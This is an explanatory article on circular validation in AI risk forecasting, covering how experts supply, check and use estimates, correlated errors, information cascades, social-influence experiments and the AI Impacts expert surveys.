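# Circular validation in AI risk forecasting: when the same experts supply, check and use the estimates

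## How a forecast can end up checked by its own authors

Circular validation occurs when the people or evidence that produced a forecast are also used to support it, so the check adds little or nothing. It can arise in any field with few experts, but forecasts of the risks from artificial intelligence (AI) are especially prone to it. The most serious of the harms they describe have never happened, so nobody can compare the forecasts with past events. The people who make the forecasts often also review them, or work for organisations that stand to gain or lose from the conclusions.

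Some AI risk forecasts give the probability of a catastrophe by a certain date. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists spent several months debating superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports that the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Other forecasts give the date when AI will reach a certain capability. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel estimated when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

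When a developer judges that a model falls below a danger level, it is also making a forecast, though the judgment seldom looks like one. Developers' safety policies set capability thresholds, levels of AI ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards or a fuller risk assessment. A developer that declares a model gives no "meaningful uplift" to someone building a biological weapon is predicting what people will fail to do with it after release. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that phrases of this kind identify a real concern but lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement.

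### Supplier, checker and user

Every such forecast involves a supplier, who provides the judgments or data; a checker, who decides whether they are sound; and a user, who acts on the result or benefits from it. A structural separation is a rule or arrangement that assigns two of these roles to different people, rather than asking one person to be impartial. An invented case shows what goes wrong without one.

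Suppose a company wants to release a new model. Its policy forbids release if the model has more than a 5% chance of helping an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen within a year. Twelve biologists supply estimates, a reviewer checks them, and the company's directors use the result.

Now let the twelve biologists review one another, so that the suppliers are also the checkers. All of them have relied on one laboratory test in which the model gave poor advice, and none of them knows that the testers had run the model without its usual search tools. Their median is 2%. Each biologist finds the others' reasoning sound, because it is the reasoning that he or she used. The shared error passes unseen, and it now has twelve endorsements. (Correlated errors like this one weaken a group's agreement even when its members never confer.)

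Suppose instead that the estimates come from biologists who do know about the fault in the test, but the company that will use the estimates decides whether the work is sound. The biologists' median is 7%. Company staff notice that the policy refers to a "dangerous" pathogen, while some of the biologists counted agents that rarely kill, so they ask for new estimates that exclude those agents. They also ask the biologists to assume that the company's filters work as designed. Both requests are defensible, and the new median is 4%. But nobody would have reread the policy if the first median had been 3%, so the company has held the higher figure to a stricter standard, even though no one has lied.

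In the final case, the company's own team both supplies and uses the estimate, and an outsider checks it. The team multiplies four probabilities: that somebody tries, that the filters fail, that the advice is good enough, and that the person can carry it out. Neutral choices would be 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, which multiply to 7%. If the team sets each of them a quarter lower, the product drops to about 2.2%. The outsider examines the numbers one at a time and finds each within the range that a competent person might choose, so the team gets the answer it wanted through small choices that each pass the check. A campaigning group that set each number a quarter higher would report about 17%.

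One organisation can also supply, check and use the estimates, as when a developer surveys its own staff on whether a model has crossed a threshold, accepts the results and acts on them.

Jackson and colleagues based their paper partly on a workshop where 22 experts discussed the same divisions in practical terms. Participants held that an organisation should not provide services to a model developer and later audit it. Some wanted developers to be responsible for producing at least the baseline risk models, with external evaluators free to validate, challenge or extend them. Under that arrangement only the checker is outside the developer, which still supplies and uses the estimates. Much therefore depends on the participants' further condition that evaluators bring independent information. An evaluator who sees only the developer's four numbers is in the same position as the outsider in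 the invented case.

### Scoring a forecast

In most forecasting, these problems have a limit, because events eventually expose a bad forecast whoever reviewed it. Resolution is the point at which people know the outcome of a forecast question and can score the forecast. Scorers look for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of things given 20%, about one in five should occur. They also use the Brier score, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* defines as the mean of the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. Two forecasts are enough to show the arithmetic:

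80% for an event that happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04  
30% for an event that does not happen: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

The forecaster's score is the mean, 0.065. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and answering 50% to every question gives 0.25. Some papers use a scale from 0 to 2. It takes many questions to judge a forecaster, because an event with a true probability of 20% still happens one time in five.

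Nobody can score a forecast of extinction by 2100 in time for the score to be useful. If extinction happens, no one will be alive to score the forecast, and otherwise the score will come after every decision the forecast might have informed. Jackson and colleagues describe the same problem for risk models generally. An insurer can test a flood risk model against flood records, but the catastrophes in AI risk models have not occurred, and the models are meant to help people avoid them.

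There is little early evidence that circular validation can be remedied by trusting the forecasters who do best on questions that resolve sooner. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, doubt that this works, because someone well calibrated on short, precise questions may be badly calibrated on long, vague ones. When 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reported correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their views on long-term risk.

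It is also mathematically difficult to detect exaggerated estimates of rare risks from forecasters' scores. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the truth. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. This affects only one question in a hundred, and there it adds on average no more than 0.0001 to the Brier score, which is far less than the variation due to luck on the other questions. They calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead. That figure assumes the two answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, their luck cancels wherever they agree, and by similar arithmetic fewer than 100,000 questions would be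 enough, though no human forecaster could answer that many with care.

Human judgment therefore stands in for the outcome, and sometimes it decides how a question resolves. The panel that gave 2050 and 2047 was estimating when more than half of its own members would agree that such an AI exists, so the forecasters will also decide whether their forecasts came true. A question in the 2022 tournament depends on whether one philosopher, Nick Bostrom, affirms by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists.

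In other cases, organisers use reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting another skilled group's forecast instead of the event itself. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend it because feedback arrives within days, while the event might take decades. They choose participants with strong records and want to validate the method against questions that do resolve, and both steps are real protections. They also concede that agreement between two teams "may reflect shared misconceptions", which would put the teams in the same position as the twelve biologists.

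### Who holds the roles in AI, and what each stands to gain

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind hold every role to some degree, since they test their models, judge the results against policies they wrote, and sell the product. A low risk estimate makes it easier to release a model, and Jackson and colleagues see strong commercial and geopolitical incentives for developers to play risks down. However, a developer can also gain from appearing powerful. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes company leaders who warn of catastrophe and then present themselves as the careful builders who must get there before someone worse. Sarma and colleagues add that optimistic forecasts of progress attract funding and talent. A developer's bias is therefore likely to make it underestimate the danger of a model awaiting release and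 predict new capabilities too early.

The evidence a forecast relies on is subject to the same pressures. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of hard math problems for testing AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know this, and it was disclosed only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance.

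Third-party evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, are meant to take over the checker's role by testing a developer's models or reviewing its risk claims from outside. But they need the developer's cooperation to see anything confidential. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, worries about companies engaging "overly-friendly evaluators". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too. Evaluators presumably also have some interest in there being a risk worth evaluating.

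Groups that work to reduce AI risk may gain from a high estimate, which helps them justify their budgets and attract recruits. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, within the AI safety community, a high personal probability of doom has become a way to signal commitment. They suspect a milder effect among forecasters, because forecasting overlaps with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement for which AI is a major concern, and because people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. These arguments are about who joins, and do not show that any individual's estimate is too high. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but set them aside because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictive policies.

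Forecasting institutes such as the Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus have a different stake, in people finding probabilities useful at all. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a Metaculus product manager, who disclosed that position, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that numerical forecasts allow accountability because others can track who is consistently right about AI progress. That is a fair point for questions that resolve. Funders, many of whom hold firm views on the risk, choose which of these organisations can afford to do the work.

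Cotra notes that scientists outside the AI companies would suffer from a catastrophe but stand to gain far less than company staff from faster AI development. That alone does not make them neutral, since an academic who has publicly dismissed or championed the risk has a reputation to protect. Governments use forecasts when they write rules, and they supply and check evidence through bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. They may also have an interest in low estimates. Jackson and colleagues recall that governments with such an interest have put pressure on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which people often propose as a model for AI.

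Different organisations can draw on the same people. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in research presented at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, describe AI safety as a single community whose members work across industry, universities and policy organisations. Paul Christiano, for example, worked at OpenAI, founded the research group in which METR began, and later headed safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. People who move between organisations in this way bring their assumptions with them as well as their knowledge.

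### The case for some overlap

Nobody can simply forbid the same experts from both making and checking forecasts, because few people have the necessary knowledge. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that useful estimates require people who understand both AI development and a field such as biology, and that such people are rarer than experts in either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, chose specialists because generalists lacked the knowledge to rate 24 separate risks, and accepted that its probabilities might be less well calibrated as a result. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey, says that its respondents have no special forecasting skill that its authors know of, but that their familiarity with the technology puts them among the people best placed to make an informed guess. Despite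 its criticism, Transformer finds the field's close social ties unsurprising given the small pool of talent, and says that they allow the information-sharing that the work requires.

An outsider who cannot follow the evidence is also a poor check. If the company in the invented case had hired a reviewer who knew no biology, the reviewer would have been independent but would have missed the fault in the laboratory test. On the 2022 tournament's AI benchmark questions, the specialists assigned a higher probability than the superforecasters did to the progress that then occurred, although both groups underestimated it.

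A forecast can still be correct when the check on it is circular. The twelve biologists' 2% might be correct if the missing search tools turn out to make no difference to the model's advice. But their review gives the directors no reason to be more confident in that figure than they were before.

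## Theory and laboratory experiments on experts who are not independent

All twelve biologists in the invented case had relied on one faulty test, so their agreement was less informative than agreement among twelve people who had worked from separate evidence. The difference depends on how strongly their errors are correlated, and under simple assumptions a formula gives its size.

### The effective number of experts

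Suppose n experts estimate the same quantity, such as the year in which AI will reach a certain capability. Each estimate's error averages zero and has variance s² (the average squared error). Any two experts' errors have correlation r, so their covariance is r times s². If r is 0, one expert's error doesn't help predict another's, and if r is 1, everyone makes the same error.

The variance of the group's average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, so the result is:

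[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

Each expert's error has a part that all the experts share, with variance rs², and a private part, with variance (1 − r)s². Averaging n estimates leaves the shared variance at rs² but reduces the private variance to (1 − r)s²/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

With m fully independent experts, the variance would be s²/m. The effective number of experts is the m that gives the same variance as the real group:

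n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 50 experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, this is 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.3) = 50 / 15.7, or about 3.2. Adding more experts hardly helps, because the effective number can never pass 1/r:

| Number of experts | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Upper limit (1/r) | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

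Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived limits of this kind for normally distributed errors and noted that they tend to be low. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, used the same result to examine how much one more expert contributes, which is usually very little. At a correlation of 0.3, a thirteenth biologist would add less than 0.04 of an independent expert.

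The spread of the answers does not reveal this, because experts with correlated errors also agree more closely. Suppose each of the 50 experts has a typical error of 10 years (s = 10). The variance among their answers would be about (1 − r)s², or 70. Someone who assumed the experts were independent would divide 70 by 50, take the square root, and conclude that the group's average had a typical error of about 1.2 years. The correct figure is the square root of 31.4, or 5.6 years.

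Researchers can measure correlations between experts in fields where the answers become known. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, studied 40 panels with 698 experts in all, who gave probability ranges for quantities in their own fields. For each answer, he noted where the true value fell within the expert's range. These positions had a mean correlation of 0.39 between experts on the same panel. If the errors in their estimates were equally correlated, a panel of average size, with 17 members, would be equivalent to about 2.3 independent experts. The correlation between positions is not quite the same as the correlation between errors, and nobody can calculate either for forecasts of human extinction. But AI experts read the same papers and often know one another, so there is no obvious reason to expect them to be more independent than Cooke's experts.

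The formula also assumes that the errors are zero on average. If everyone has a bias b in the same direction, the average squared error of the group's estimate is b² plus the variance above, and adding experts does not reduce b². If fifty forecasters tend to put a date 15 years too early, their average will be about 15 years too early, even if r is 0. In the 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters both underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. Combining their forecasts would not have removed this shared error, which became known only because those questions resolved.

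### Counting one piece of evidence several times

Double counting means treating several reports based on one piece of evidence as several pieces of evidence. Its effect is easiest to calculate in odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

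Suppose a laboratory result has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of a claim that began at 10%:

Counted once: 1/9 × 3 = 3/9, or a probability of 25%  
Counted three times: 1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/9, or a probability of 75%

A director who treats three reports based on that one result as separate findings will therefore move from thinking the claim unlikely to thinking it probable. If twelve biologists each reported the result and the director counted all twelve reports separately, the director's probability would exceed 99.99%. Intelligence agencies call a version of this problem circular reporting, in which information from one source arrives through several channels.

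In practice, experts usually share some evidence and have some of their own. Suppose two experts have both read the laboratory result, and each also has private evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. Each would correctly multiply the odds by 6. When their reports are combined, the shared result should count only once, so the odds should be multiplied by 3 × 2 × 2 = 12, which gives a probability of 57%. Multiplying by 6 twice would count the shared result twice and give 80%. Combining the reports correctly requires knowing what evidence each expert used, and a list of their probabilities does not include that information.

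### Information cascades

People can also lose their independence by reasoning sensibly from one another's conclusions. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, published models of this. In a simple version, people take turns saying whether a claim is true. Each person has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, and hears the earlier answers but not the clues behind them. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own clue.

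The first person has only a private clue and follows it. The second person can infer that clue from the first person's answer. If the second person's own clue agrees with it, they give the same answer. If it disagrees, the evidence is balanced and they follow their own clue. In both cases, the two answers reveal the clues behind them.

Suppose the first two people both answered "true". The third person then knows of two clues in favour, which outweigh one private clue against, and so answers "true" whatever their own clue is. The fourth person understands this and learns nothing from the third answer. The fourth and everyone after them therefore have the same two clues in favour, and also answer "true" whatever their own clues are. If the first two people had disagreed, their clues would have cancelled out and the process would have begun again with the third and fourth.

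The first two people are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so a cascade is wrong in 9 of 58 cases, or about 16%. If 51 people wrote down their clues separately and took a vote, the majority would be wrong about 0.1% of the time. Nobody in the cascade has made a mistake or given in to pressure. The later clues are lost because people hear only conclusions. If the third person said "true, but my own clue pointed the other way", the fourth would have a reason to use their own clue again.

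Forecasters do not give their estimates in such a strict order, and many publish their reasoning. The model fits best when people pass on a number, such as a date for advanced AI or a probability of doom, without the reasoning behind it.

### Why a source cannot certify itself

The philosopher William Alston called an argument epistemically circular when it relies on a source to show that the same source is reliable. His main example was perception. Anyone who argues that the senses are reliable because they have usually been right must have used the senses to find out that they were right.

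Jonathan Vogel gave a more everyday example. A driver called Roxanne trusts her car's fuel gauge, though she has never checked it. When the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and then that the gauge was right on this occasion. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge has a perfect record and must be reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Stewart Cohen argued that the problem affects any theory that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know it is reliable, because such a theory seems to make the source's reliability far too easy to establish.

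A match is evidence that the gauge works only if a match is more likely when the gauge works than when it does not. Roxanne would record a match in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her odds that the gauge works should not change. A dipstick measurement would be a real check because it might differ from the gauge's reading.

A source's own outputs can still reveal a fault. If Roxanne's gauge swung from full to empty while the car was parked, she would have reason to distrust it. Similarly, an expert who gives incompatible answers to two versions of a question must be wrong at least once. But consistency does not show that either the gauge or the expert is accurate.

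Forecasters are in Roxanne's position when they defend an estimate by pointing out that colleagues who use the same model get a similar number. Alston did not conclude that people should stop trusting their senses, partly because people have nothing to replace them with. AI forecasters have somewhat less excuse, since they can test parts of their reasoning on questions that resolve and on evidence they did not produce.

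### Majorities and shared evidence

The best-known mathematical argument for trusting agreement concerns yes-or-no questions. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if each member of a group is more likely than not to be right, and members are right or wrong independently of one another, the chance that a majority vote is right rises toward 100% as the group grows. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of 11 people is right about 75% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 people about 98%.

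The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that people who do not influence one another may still not be independent in the sense that Condorcet needed. Secret ballots prevent one vote from affecting another, but votes can still have common causes, such as the same witness reports, the same methods and concepts, or the same hot room. When one person is wrong, it becomes more likely that a common cause was misleading, and therefore that others are wrong too.

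Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, distinguish several meanings of independence according to what causes people's opinions. If most people blindly follow one opinion leader, the majority is no more likely to be right than the leader. If people judge for themselves, their opinions should be independent given all their common causes. This satisfies the independence assumption of Condorcet's theorem but creates a difficulty with his other assumption, that each person is more likely to be right than wrong. The common causes include the evidence, and when the evidence is misleading, most people will probably be wrong. In those cases, a larger group is more likely to reach the wrong answer.

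Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that as such a jury grows, the chance of a correct verdict approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, not certainty. Suppose the evidence points the right way 80% of the time, and each juror reads it correctly 90% of the time. One juror alone is right in 74% of cases (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, since a juror who misreads misleading evidence is right by accident). With an unlimited number of jurors, this rises only to 80%, because the extra jurors correct one another's misreadings but cannot correct for misleading evidence that they all share.

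### Deference in AI timelines

Many people's opinions about AI may come from a much smaller number of people. Sam Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a post on an effective altruism forum, suspected that only a small fraction of the people who state a timeline (a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive) have worked one out themselves. Clarke also suspected that people in the community treat one another's timelines as independent, even though everything the community knows about the subject may come from the same small set of people, perhaps ten.

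He expected people to be too confident because they thought they had more evidence than they did. Hearing the same views repeatedly might also lead them to believe that the question was largely settled. He also expected that groups whose members talked to each other a great deal would converge for no good reason, and that people who never said how they chose whom to trust would have no occasion to notice that they were choosing badly.

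Clarke asked people to say whom they defer to and how, and to ask others how they arrived at their views. He did not ask them to stop deferring, since most have no time to do anything else. In one of his model answers, the speaker admits to having put numbers into somebody else's forecasting framework after half an hour's thought, without knowing whether the framework's assumptions are sound. In another, the speaker defers to Ajeya Cotra because she seems to have thought about the matter most.

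Clarke only suspected this. "Ten" was an example, and the post contains no data on who follows whom. It links to a voluntary survey on the subject, but such a survey can only collect the names that people are aware of and willing to give. If Clarke was right, the effective number of experts would be below ten, because the ten would not be independent of each other either. With a correlation of 0.3 between them, they would be worth about 2.7 independent experts, however many people repeated their views.

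One reader replied that people can find it hard to recognise their own deference. When a trusted person gives technical reasons for a date, a listener may think the reasons were persuasive when it was really their trust in the speaker that persuaded them. The speaker may also have left out the arguments against that date.

Another reader recalled asking roughly a dozen people in 2018 why they expected a certain AI capability soon. They said that intelligent people they trusted were saying so. The reader then questioned a couple of those trusted people and traced the view to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The capability arrived about a year later, so Hassabis and everyone who deferred to him were right. That is a good argument for listening to Hassabis, but the dozen people who agreed with him added no evidence.

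### Experiments on social influence

Psychologists and network scientists have tested what happens when people see one another's estimates, using questions with known answers. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with 144 students at ETH Zurich, divided into 12 groups of 12. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006, giving five successive estimates for each.

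On two of the questions, the students learned nothing about the others' estimates. On two others, they saw the group's average after each round, and on the remaining two they saw everyone's individual estimates. The researchers paid them only for accuracy, not for agreeing with the group.

The first estimates contained some very high guesses. For the murders, the true figure was 198 and the ordinary average was 838, but the geometric mean, on which extreme guesses have less effect, was 174. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean as the group's answer. When the students could see other people's estimates, their own moved much closer together, but the error of the group's answer did not fall significantly. (It fell slightly where students saw the average. Lorenz and colleagues think this happened because that average was too high and pulled up guesses that were mostly too low.)

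They also examined what an outsider would learn from the range of answers. If the 12 estimates are sorted from lowest to highest, the truth ideally lies between the sixth and seventh. After social influence, the truth lay about one place further from the middle than it did without such influence. An outsider who relied on the middle of the range would therefore have been more likely to miss the truth, although the group appeared more certain. The students also rated themselves as more confident.

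This looks like circular validation produced in a laboratory within a few minutes. However, the result is less damaging than it first appears, because of an identity that Lorenz and colleagues themselves use. The squared error of the group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 80 and 110. Their average is 95:

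Members' average squared error: (400 + 100)/2 = 250  
Variance of their estimates: (225 + 225)/2 = 225  
Squared error of the average: 250 − 225 = 25

If they compare answers and both settle on 95, the variance drops to 0 and the squared error of the average is still 25. The group's average is no more accurate, but each member is now only 5 away from the truth. Likewise, if the students' estimates converged while the group's error stayed the same, the students must have become more accurate on average. A later reanalysis of the data confirmed that they had.

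Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola went further in a 2017 reply, arguing that social influence can also improve the group's answer. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes their experiment. They recruited 1,360 people online and had them estimate quantities in pictures, such as the calories in a plate of food, three times each. Most belonged to networks of 40 and saw the average estimate of the people they were connected to before revising their own. Everyone in the decentralised networks had the same number of connections, while one randomly chosen person in each centralised network had far more than anyone else. A control group revised its estimates without seeing any others.

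In the decentralised networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43%, much as in Zurich. But individuals' average error fell by 23%, the error of the group's median by 12%, and that of its mean by 10%. In the control group, individual error fell by only 3%, and the group's answers did not improve significantly. Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect gains of this size.

The mean improved because people whose first estimates were accurate revised them less than people whose first estimates were poor, so the others' estimates moved towards theirs. Accurate people still revised less after the researchers controlled for how far each person's estimate had been from their neighbours' estimates. The groups where this tendency was strongest also improved the most.

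In the centralised networks, the change in accuracy depended on the central person's first estimate. The error of the mean fell by 43% when that estimate lay in the direction that would correct the group, and rose by 19% when it lay in the other direction. Across all trials, there was no reliable improvement. The spread of estimates fell by 42%, almost exactly as much as in the decentralised networks, so an observer who saw only the convergence could not have told which groups had improved.

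Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, treats centralisation as the key network property for the accuracy of crowds. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, disagree that network structure alone determines accuracy. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that centralised influence did better when a few of the first estimates were extremely high, while decentralised influence did better when the first estimates lacked such extremes. A few wild guesses can badly distort a mean, but a randomly chosen central person is unlikely to have made one of them. Some AI timelines give very distant dates, but surveys and tournaments usually report the median, which extreme answers hardly affect, so this advantage of centralisation probably matters less for them.

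### Which network the AI risk community resembles

If Clarke's suspicion is right, the community that forecasts AI risk is closer to the centralised condition, with several people at the centre instead of one. The close ties among its members, described in the previous section, are consistent with this but do not prove it, because a dense network in which everyone listens equally to everyone else would be decentralised.

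AI forecasting also differs from the experiment in ways that could make social influence either less or more harmful. Becker and his colleagues chose the central person at random, whereas people such as Cotra became influential by doing detailed work on the question. That should make them better than a random choice, though people can also become influential by speaking early or memorably. AI forecasters exchange arguments as well as numbers, which gives them a chance to correct an influential person's mistake. However, the decentralised groups in the experiment improved because accurate people changed their estimates less. Someone guessing the calories in a meal has years of experience with food and some sense of how good the guess is. People forecasting an unprecedented catastrophe probably have no comparable sense, and if the more confident forecasters are not more accurate, the most stubborn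 ones will move the group's estimate in an arbitrary direction.

Researchers could test whether influence is centralised by collecting forecasts privately before people see anyone else's, and again afterwards. Influence would be centralised if the second set moved towards a few well-known forecasts and not towards the group's first average. Researchers could also check whether other forecasts shift soon after a prominent forecaster publishes a new date. A general shift would suggest deference, provided that no major AI news had given everyone the same reason to change. Finally, they could compare errors on resolved questions. If people who cite the same few sources make more similar errors than people who do not, that similarity gives a rough estimate of r, at least for short-term questions.

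### When experts agree because the evidence is good

Experts may agree because they have all seen the same good evidence. Astronomers agree on the date of the next eclipse, and using the same laws of motion does not make their prediction less credible. A high correlation between AI experts could likewise mean that they are well informed.

This is correct about the truth of the forecast. Dietrich and List's result implies that a large group that reads shared evidence competently is about as reliable as the evidence. An outsider should therefore often trust a group with excellent evidence over a more varied group that has seen less. But however many people in the group agree, their agreement is mainly a sign that they have read the evidence correctly, and it cannot show that the evidence is sound. Astronomers' confidence in their eclipse forecasts is justified because eclipses have occurred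 when predicted for centuries.

Cooke's panels illustrate how little we can learn from agreement without such a record. Across the 40 panels, agreement among the experts did not predict the panel's performance. The experts who agreed most with their colleagues tended to be the more accurate ones in panels whose probability ranges were accurate on the whole, and the less accurate ones in poor panels. Cooke could tell the two kinds of panel apart because he had the true values.

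The 2022 tournament also gave direct evidence that people can share the same information about AI risk and still reach different estimates. After months of debate, the two groups' median estimates of the chance of extinction from AI still differed by a factor of about eight. The members of each group must therefore agree with one another partly for reasons other than the arguments, such as a common background or common assumptions about where the burden of proof lies. The difference between the groups does not show which one is wrong.

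Asking people what would change their minds can sometimes distinguish informed agreement from deference. Someone who has weighed the evidence can usually name a result that would raise or lower their estimate, and will change it if that result appears, while someone who is deferring tends to wait for the person they trust to change theirs. Agreement is also stronger evidence when people reach it from different data. If six of the twelve biologists had used the faulty test and the other six had run their own test with the search tools switched on, matching medians of 2% would have been good evidence that the missing tools made little difference. The company in that example would learn more by paying for a second test than by asking a thirteenth biologist about the first.

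## Surveys of AI experts: who is asked, who answers and how the question is put

Surveys reach far more people than the twelve biologists in the invented case, but most record opinions without the evidence behind them. A well-run survey can show what a defined group believes, but not that the group is right, because its members may all have relied on the same papers and made the same mistake.

Finding out what the group believes is hard. Organisers invite people from a list, called the sampling frame, and anyone not on it cannot answer. Non-response distorts the result if people who ignore the invitation hold different views from those who accept it. Self-selection occurs when people take part because the subject already interests them.

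*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard University event estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, while AI researchers who were asked almost the same question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Self-selection probably explains much of the difference, but the audience also answered more than two years later, chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and did not consist mainly of AI researchers.

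### The AI Impacts surveys

The researchers' 5% comes from the best-known series of surveys in the field, run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in a journal in October 2025, reports the latest published edition. In October 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Their 2022 edition covered only two of the conferences and received 738 responses.

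Everyone estimated how likely it was that machines able to outperform people at every task would lead to an extremely bad long-run outcome, "e.g. human extinction". The median was 5% and the mean 9%. Most respondents also answered one of three more specific questions, assigned at random:

| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
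| Human inability to control AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control should not be rated more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet its median estimate is twice as high. This exaggerates the difference in opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, and the median jumps from one to the other once half of them answer 10% or more. That share was 47% for the general question and 51% for the question about loss of control, and a difference of that size between two random groups may well be chance. A newspaper could therefore report that the estimated risk had doubled when opinion had barely changed.

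The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in 2016 and 2022. The share of respondents who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, and Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. In early 2026, the AI Impacts blog still listed nothing newer than the 2023 survey. The published answers therefore predate most of the AI systems now in use.

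### How much non-response could matter

The 47% in the table has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, but this allows only for chance. If none of the 85% who did not respond would have answered 10% or more, the share among everyone invited would be 0.15 × 47%, or about 7%. If all of them would have, it would be 92%. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about why people did not respond.

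If researchers who would answer 10% or more were twice as likely to take part as the others, the true share of such researchers would be about 31%. If they were three times as likely, it would be about 23%. Many researchers would still be worried, but not nearly half.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written in reply to critics, Grace argues that the actual bias is small. The invitation gave the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team paid respondents and sent many reminders, which should have brought in people with little interest in the subject. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people left when they saw the questions on extinction. Grace also compared response rates between groups. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes. People who had studied in Asia also took part less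 often, but they gave higher estimates of extinction risk.

Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among people who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so people with a professional interest in extinction risk cannot have produced that figure.

But the same result makes the 5% less valuable as expert judgment. Some of these respondents could not remember thinking about the subject, and even for the most engaged of them it had come up in conversation only a few times. If their median was the same as everyone else's, the figure may depend little on knowledge of AI. It could be a considered view that most researchers reach quickly, or a convenient small number for a possibility they do not want to dismiss. Grace says that the forecasts are rough and that their main use is to disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI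 is worried. The survey is good evidence against that claim, even if the true share of worried researchers is well below 47%.

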